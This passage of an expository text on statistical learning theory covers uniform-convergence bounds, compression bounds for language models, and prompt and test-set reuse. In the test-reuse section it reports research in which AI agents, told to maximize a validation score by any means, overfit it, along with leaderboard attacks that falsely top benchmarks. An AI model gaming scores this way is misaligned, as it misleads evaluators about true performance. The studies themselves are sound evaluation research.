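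They found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. Its test error fell roughly like 1/√n. Moving each training point to the other sphere and changing its label produced an equally likely sample, and the network misclassified every point in it.

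*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why this is consistent with the theorem that a learnable binary class must have uniform convergence. In that theorem, a class is learnable only if learning succeeds under every distribution. Here uniform convergence fails for one algorithm on one distribution, and learning can still succeed in that case.

### Two ways to use uniform convergence anyway

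Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned function. Let h be the learned function and q a simpler function, possibly random, that behaves similarly. Then

R(h) − Rₙ(h) = [R(h) − R(q)] + [R(q) − Rₙ(q)] + [Rₙ(q) − Rₙ(h)].

Only the middle bracket requires uniform convergence, and only over the possible substitutes. The other two need a separate argument that h and q perform similarly.

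In one example, each input has 100 bits, and the correct label depends on whether at most half of them are 1. The learned classifier errs only on the exact opposites of training inputs, unless those are also in the training set. With 1,000 examples, its risk is at most 1,000/2¹⁰⁰. But it gets the sample of opposites entirely wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before. The substitute discards the first 20 bits of every training input and fills them in at random for each prediction. It rarely errs on the opposites, and the resulting bound on the expected gap for the original classifier is about 0.014.

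The classifier's risk was already obvious in this example, so the bound only illustrates the method. The method is more informative for linear regression with noisy labels, where the substitute is the function that the learner would have returned from noiseless labels. Negrea and colleagues use it to recover known conditions under which fitting the noise does little harm.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) keeps the learned function but restricts the comparison to functions that fit the training sample exactly. This avoids the reversed samples, because a classifier that gets every example in a reversed sample wrong doesn't fit that sample and is excluded from the comparison.

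They study linear regression with Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance σ². The inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, and T is the expected squared length of the weak part. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most B that fits the sample exactly has a squared-error risk of at most about B²T/n, provided that B is at least the length of the true weight vector w*. Under suitable conditions, the shortest vector that fits the sample has length at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T). Substituting this for B gives a risk of at most about

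(σ + ‖w*‖ √(T/n))².

If σ and ‖w*‖ are 1 and T/n is 0.01, the bound is 1.21, while no predictor can have a risk below 1. As T/n goes to zero, the bound approaches the noise variance, even though the training error is always zero. A bound with an extra factor of 2 would never get below 2σ², so the leading constant has to be exact. This restricted kind of uniform convergence can therefore explain why a function that has memorized noise still predicts well. So far the theorem covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and no comparable result exists for deep networks.

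### What a bound must know about the algorithm

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that if n is at most half the VC dimension, no bound or other formula that depends only on the class, the sample and the learned function can estimate the risk with an error below about 1/8 for all algorithms and all realizable distributions. Every such formula fails for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider.

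The number 1/8 comes from the setting used to show why an infinite VC dimension rules out learning. The shattered points are equally likely, and the learner has seen at most half of them. If the learned function fits the sample and happens to be the true function, its risk is 0. If the labels of the unseen points are random, its risk is about 1/4 or more. The sample and the learned function can be the same in both cases, so any estimate of the risk is off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

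The 48-layer network, with a VC dimension of at least 2.7 billion, is well inside this range for any existing set of labeled images. It is debatable which published bounds the theorem covers. Gastpar and colleagues include most norm-based bounds but acknowledge that others disagree.

A bound may also use knowledge of the algorithm, but there is a provable trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how accurately such a bound can estimate its risk. Parity functions, which output whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s, are an example. If an algorithm can learn a suitable subset of these functions from few examples, no formula can estimate its risk to within 1/4 on all parity functions. A tight bound therefore needs assumptions about the distribution as well as the algorithm. These results don't limit estimates from held-out data, which provide information that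 the training sample does not contain.

### Language models that read each document once

Developers of large language models often train on most documents only once. If they measure the loss on each new document before using it to update the weights, the document serves as a fresh test example.

Suppose the documents are independent and the loss is between 0 and 1. Given everything that happened earlier, the expected loss on the next document equals the current model's risk. Hoeffding's inequality extends to sums of this kind, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

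average risk of the models during training ≤ average loss on new documents + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For a million documents and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.0012. The formula contains no VC dimension, norm or number of weights, because it involves no comparison of the functions in the class. It would hold even for a class that shatters sets of every size.

The guarantee applies to the average over all the models in the training run. The final model is usually better than that average, but the guarantee does not cover it, and the simplest check is to test it on fresh documents. The argument fails if the data contains duplicate documents or if training makes a second pass through the data, because the model is then tested on text it has already trained on. In single-pass training there is little gap between training and test loss, but why the loss falls so low still needs explaining.

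### Bounds for compressed language models

A different approach does bound the risk of a single final model. Choose a way of encoding models as strings of bits before seeing the data, such that no code is the beginning of another. A model with a code of b bits gets weight 2⁻ᵇ, and these weights add up to at most 1. As in structural risk minimization, we divide δ according to the weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

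R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Encoding GPT-2 Small at 16 bits per weight takes about two billion bits. With eight million documents, the penalty is 9.3, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would require a code of at most 29 kilobytes. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise finds that VC and Rademacher bounds, and many PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights, are often vacuous for language models.

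In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and coauthors obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models by restricting training to weight changes that take few bits to describe. In 2025 Marc Finzi and coauthors treated each token as a data point, comparing its loss with the loss expected given all earlier tokens. Their bound depends on the number of weights per token, the variance of the loss and the error from rounding the weights. They found that the variance and the rounding error fall as models grow, so larger models can have smaller bounds if the data grow in proportion. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models that learn from answers a program can check.

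*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's loss using the number of features from a fixed dictionary that are active in the model, instead of the number of weights. The table gives its bounds in bits per token, where lower is better. The third column gives the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens.

| Model | Measured loss | Uniform guessing | Bound, 32,000 calibration samples | Bound, 200,000 calibration samples |
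|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.4 | 15.62 | 20.11 | 14.84 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.4 | 17.97 | 15.42 | 13.60 |

A loss of 7.4 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 165 equally likely tokens. The better bound for GPT-2 Small guarantees only the equivalent of choosing among 29,000, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. This bound is not vacuous, but it is far too weak to distinguish a good language model from a poor one. Such a bound also covers only average loss on text from the same source, so it does not guarantee that the model's answers are true or that the model will do well on other kinds of text.

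Zhang and Louis raise a further objection to compression bounds, based on a 2022 method by Lotfi and coauthors for image classifiers. The compressed networks made many errors on the training set, and their training error rose toward their test error as the sample grew. The complexity term hardly changed with the sample size or between easy and hard datasets. The bound was therefore tight mainly because the training error was already high. The bound is valid for the compressed network, but it does little to explain why the original network, which makes almost no training errors, also does well on new images.

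### Preferring simple functions

Many researchers concluded from these failures that deep learning needs a new theory. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest looking beyond uniform convergence, to stability for example. In 2025 Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that the existing theory is enough if it replaces the hard limit on the function class with a soft preference for simple functions. In his view, a network that can represent almost any function can still generalize, as long as training favors simple functions that fit the data.

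The bound for compressed models supports this argument because it can differ between real and random labels. Encoding 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that fits them all cannot usually have a shorter code. Its penalty is then at least 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for random labels. If a network that fits the real labels has a code of 10,000 bits, its penalty is 0.26. This kind of bound can therefore explain the random-label experiment. But someone still has to find the short code, and the bound does not explain why training leads to functions that have one.

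Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, tries to explain the preference itself. It studies Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights given the data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, summarize the main result. The negative logarithm of the probability near a solution is, up to smaller terms and a constant shared by all solutions,

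n × (training loss) + λ ln n.

The learning coefficient λ is low when many nearby settings of the weights have almost the same loss. Suppose one solution's loss is 0.001 higher than another's, but its λ is 50 lower. The formula favors this simpler solution up to about 670,000 examples and the more accurate one after that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that ordinary training does not necessarily find the most probable weights, although in experiments the theory has been a useful guide to how networks develop.

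Joar Skalse, whose overview of VC theory gave the sample sizes for infinite classes, argued in a debate with proponents of singular learning theory that a finite VC dimension already explains why a learner does well with unlimited data. A critic replied that the bounds are much looser than what networks achieve in practice, so a finite VC dimension is far from fully explaining generalization. Skalse agreed that classical theory is inadequate when the sample is small enough for the learner's inductive bias to matter, and that it is of little use when the distribution changes.

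Skalse objects to singular learning theory because a low λ depends on how the weights represent functions. One could design a network with many redundant weights for some complicated function, and that function would then have a low λ without being a sensible guess about real data. Defenders of the theory reply that it explains why Bayesian learners generalize well when solutions with low λ fit the data. They accept that it does not explain why networks have such solutions for natural data, or establish how far the result applies to gradient descent.

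## Cases where the bounds give usable numbers

The bounds for whole networks are weak because they must cover every function that training could reach. In many applications, though, someone else has already trained the large model, and the labeled examples are used only to choose a cut-off, a prompt or a final layer. If the model's weights do not depend on those examples, the bound has to cover only the functions that this choice could produce, however many weights the model has. The bounds below hold with 95% confidence, except for published ones, which keep the confidence levels used in their papers.

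### Choosing a cut-off on one score

Suppose a network scores each mango for taste, and a packing plant wants a cut-off above which it sells mangoes as premium. Let F(t) be the true fraction of mangoes with a score of at most t, and Fₙ(t) the fraction in a sample of n. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers all cut-offs at once:

P(|Fₙ(t) − F(t)| > ε for some t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 2,000 mangoes, every fraction is within 0.030 of its true value. The 1971 VC inequality gives 0.225 for the same class.

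The right side equals Hoeffding's bound for a single cut-off, even though the inequality covers all cut-offs at once. This is possible because gaps at neighboring cut-offs are nearly the same. If F is continuous, replacing each score x by F(x) makes the scores uniform between 0 and 1, so the distribution of the largest gap doesn't depend on F. For large n, the gap times √n then behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. This path rises above λ with probability exactly exp(−2λ²), and the factor 2 allows for gaps in both directions. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published the inequality in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front. Pascal Massart proved in 1990 that the constant can be 2, and Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, note that no smaller constant works.

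A cut-off's error rate is the fraction of mangoes that are bad and score above it plus the fraction that are good and score below it. To bound the error in estimating the first fraction, we give every good mango a score lower than any cut-off and apply the inequality. For the second, we give every bad mango a score higher than any cut-off and apply it again. With δ split between the two, each estimate is within 0.033 of the true fraction, so the estimated error rate of every cut-off is within 0.066 of the true rate.

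All this assumes a single score fixed in advance. If the plant also picks the best of 20 scores, the union bound raises the error bound from 0.030 to 0.041. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) gives tighter, variance-sensitive versions for cut-offs that very few or nearly all mangoes exceed.

### Choosing a prompt

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do with each input. Choosing the best of 1,000 prompts on 5,000 labeled examples is ERM over a finite class, and the union bound limits the gap between each prompt's measured error and its true error to 0.033. The chosen prompt is therefore at most 6.5 percentage points worse than the best of the 1,000.

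Often there is no list of candidate prompts in advance, because a person or a program rewrites the prompt after looking at its errors. The bound must then cover every prompt that could result. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, covering all prompts of 20 tokens raises the gap to 0.148. For prompts of 2,000 tokens, the bound is vacuous. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed, and both grow in proportion to the length of the prompt, apart from smaller factors.

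Counting all prompts equally makes the bound looser than necessary, since most strings of tokens are gibberish. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) weight each prompt by the probability a language model assigns it. As in structural risk minimization, the penalty then depends on the negative logarithm of that probability, so the penalty is small for ordinary wording. They tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the class description that fits it best. On ImageNet, handwritten descriptions had a test error of 25.6%. The weighted bound was 31.9%, compared with 44.8% from counting all prompts equally and 93.0% from an earlier bound on a whole network.

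They also searched for descriptions automatically, then repeated the search after randomly changing some training labels. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, whereas the networks in the random-label experiment fitted random labels almost perfectly. The bounds assume that CLIP never trained on the examples used to choose the prompt. Nobody outside its developer can check this, because the training data is not public.

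With little data, the choice of weights matters more. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* conditions the language model on a short description of the task, which makes suitable prompts more probable. For detecting hate speech with 160 examples, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. The 46.8% bound omits a factor of 2 in the last term of the paper's formula, and including it would give 61%. But the formula only approximates the underlying inequality, and solving that inequality numerically gives 37%, even at 95% confidence. If the same prompt had a similar error rate on 160 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of about 21%.

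Many people optimize prompts on far fewer examples than any of these bounds require. For 1,000 prompts and 30 examples, the union bound allows a gap of 0.42. *MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts optimized on 30 examples scored 34.0% on test questions, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the best of seven prompts raised the score from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks. Even if the seven prompts had been fixed in advance, the union bound would allow a gap of 0.34 with 24 tasks. The loss was smaller in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), where accuracy across 17 optimized prompts rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation data and 5.2 points on the test data.

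Small samples can also hide differences. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right and then differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out examples. But 120 examples determine each accuracy only to within 13.5 points, so even that difference may be due to chance.

### Fitting a linear classifier on frozen features

A common way to reuse a large model is to freeze its weights, use it to turn each input into a list of features, and train only a linear classifier on them. With 4,096 features and an offset, half-spaces have VC dimension d = 4,097. For n = 50,000 examples, √(d/n) is 0.29, and the 1971 inequality, with its constants and logarithm, bounds the gap by 1.66. Even if the classifier made no errors on the sample, Portier's realizable bound would only limit its risk to 50%. Better constants can't bring a guarantee on expected estimation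 error for every distribution below about 0.05, because any learner has an expected estimation error of at least 0.17√(d/n) on some distribution.

Extra structure helps the bounds give usable numbers. The table assumes that features and weights have length at most 1, and the results on the examples are made up but plausible.

| What limits the choice | Result on the examples | Bound on the error rate |
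|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the 4,096 features | 5% errors | vacuous |
| A margin of 0.1 | 8% of examples below the margin | 17.5% |
| Any ten of the features | 8% errors | 12.9% |
| Training on 40,000 examples, testing on 10,000 | 5% errors on the 10,000 | 6.2% |

The sparse bound accounts for choosing the ten features on the same data, which adds 68 to the logarithm. The held-out bound is much tighter here, and it would be the same with a million features.

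A classifier with a smaller bound can also have a higher test error. Akinwande and colleagues compared prompts for CLIP with a linear classifier on CLIP's features, using 20 examples from each of ten classes of small images. The prompts had a bound of 63% and a test error of 13.8%, while the linear classifier had a bound of 259% and a test error of 3.8%.

### Using the same test set many times

Researchers often compare models on the same public test set for years. The best score is then partly luck, for the same reason that ERM's empirical risk is too optimistic. Uniform convergence over the models compared limits how much luck can contribute. For 1,000 models fixed in advance and 10,000 test examples, there is at least a 95% probability that every score is within about 2.3 percentage points of the model's true accuracy.

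In practice researchers design new models after seeing earlier scores, which can make the gap between test score and true accuracy much larger. Suppose 1,000 classifiers answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random. If we reverse every classifier that scores below 50% and then take a majority vote of all 1,000, the vote scores about 60% on the test set, although its accuracy on new questions is 50%. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015. The union bound still holds if we count all the models that could have resulted, not just those submitted. Each score determined only whether to reverse one classifier, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes, and the bound on the gap is 0.187.

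Ordinary research has done far less damage than this. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the pattern of the drops doesn't fit severe overfitting to the old test sets. Overfitting should have made later models lose more, because their designers had more old scores to learn from. The more accurate models lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by selecting only the easiest new images.

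Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of reusing a test set directly by training 36,000 models. For each architecture, they tried 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and chose the best on either a validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised test accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language task. For 30 models and 10,000 test examples, the union bound allows a gap of 1.9 points between test accuracy and true accuracy.

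When every architecture was tuned on the test set, the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and only two pairs of adjacent entries swapped places. When just one was tuned this way, 18 of the 40 entries moved above another entry. Publishing scores tuned on the test set is therefore fairly harmless if everyone does it, but unfair if only some do. But random search makes little use of earlier scores, so a search that used them more could inflate the results further.

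One explanation for the small effect is that successful models are easy to describe. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents develop models for eight datasets. In one experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, about 14 million possible histories lead to the seventh improvement. A union bound over these histories limits the gap between validation and true performance to 4.7 points for 5,000 validation examples. The observed gaps between validation and held-out results were at most 1.9 points, and the agents did as well as when they saw full scores.

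In another experiment, a fresh agent got only the training data and a 32-token summary of the strategy. It matched the original model to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, but those gains all disappeared when another agent worked from a short summary.

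Benchmarks with many separate scores may be less safe. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards where users can weight several criteria as they like. If only the best score so far has to be accurate, the test-set size needed for k submissions grows like log k when the number of criteria is fixed. It grows like √k when the number of criteria is proportional to log k, because so many submissions can then be the best under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by combining existing models at random and voting, as in the example above. The attacker falsely came first in 95% of trials when the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one dominated, and in 49% when it revealed only new records in the overall score. These attacks used thousands of submissions, and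 nobody knows how often normal development comes close to them.

### Comparing generative models

A generative model produces new images, text or tunes, so there is no error rate to measure. One alternative is to measure how well a class of test functions can distinguish the model's output from real data. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their average values of f, over all functions f in the class. If the class contains every function with values in [0, 1], this is the total variation distance. If it contains all 1-Lipschitz functions, it is the Wasserstein distance.

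Suppose we know the model's distribution but have only a sample of real data. If we replace the real data's true averages with sample averages, the distance changes by at most Δ, the largest gap between the two averages for any function in the class. Uniform convergence therefore lets us estimate the distance. Aiyer and colleagues prove that uniform convergence is also necessary when the test functions are bounded. In that case, we can estimate the distance to any accuracy, whatever the real distribution, if and only if the class has finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale.

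If the condition fails, we can still compare two models up to a factor of 3. Choose a test function f that separates models A and B as well as possible. This takes no real data, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough to estimate the real average of f. Pick the model whose average is closer to it, say A. Ignoring sampling error, the argument has three steps:

1. On f, A is no farther from the real data than B is, and B is at most its full distance D from the real data.
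2. A and B therefore differ by at most 2D on f, and no test function separates them better.
3. By the triangle inequality, A is at most 2D + D = 3D from the real data.

With 10,000 real examples and functions between 0 and 1, sampling error adds at most 0.027.

No method can guarantee a smaller factor for such a class. For total variation on N points, any factor below 3 requires at least order √N examples. Aiyer and colleagues show that any class whose dimension is infinite at some scale contains copies of this problem for every N. They draw many separate batches of points from a huge shattered set and treat each batch as one point, which makes distances between mixtures of batches almost exactly proportional to total variation distances. This step needs the optimal-scale theorem because an extra factor of 2 would destroy the proportionality.

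Even when the dimension is finite, estimating the distance can take many examples. For Lipschitz functions in ten dimensions, halving the error takes roughly a thousand times as many examples. The distance is much easier to estimate for linear test functions of norm at most 1, on features of length at most 1. It is then the length of the difference between the two mean feature vectors, and 10,000 real examples determine it to within 0.035. But it is zero whenever the means agree, even if the distributions are otherwise very different.

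A model that only outputs random examples from a large training set is close to the real distribution in any distance that we can estimate by uniform convergence. We therefore can't conclude from a small distance that a model produces anything new.

### A checklist for a stated bound

1. Did anyone fix the class before seeing the data? If not, count everything that could have resulted, including features, stopping times and rewritten prompts. For a pretrained model, also ask whether it trained on the examples. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 38.2% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes this more likely.
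2. Are the examples independent? As with duplicated records, 5,000 questions about 500 documents may count as only 500 examples. The bound for 1,000 prompts then rises from 0.033 to 0.103.
3. Does the deployed system face the same distribution? The new ImageNet test set had a sampling error of about one point, but accuracy fell by more than ten points. *TextReg* (2026) warns that an optimized prompt can do well on held-out examples from the same source and still get worse on related tasks.
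4. Is the number below the trivial one? If 10% of messages are spam, a filter that never flags anything has an error rate of 10%. A bound of 12% does not show that a filter is any better than that.
5. Would a held-out set do better? For one finished predictor it usually does, since 1,000 fresh examples determine its error rate to within 0.043. A uniform bound is more useful when there are too few examples to split, or when, as for the fruit buyer, the choice may change later.
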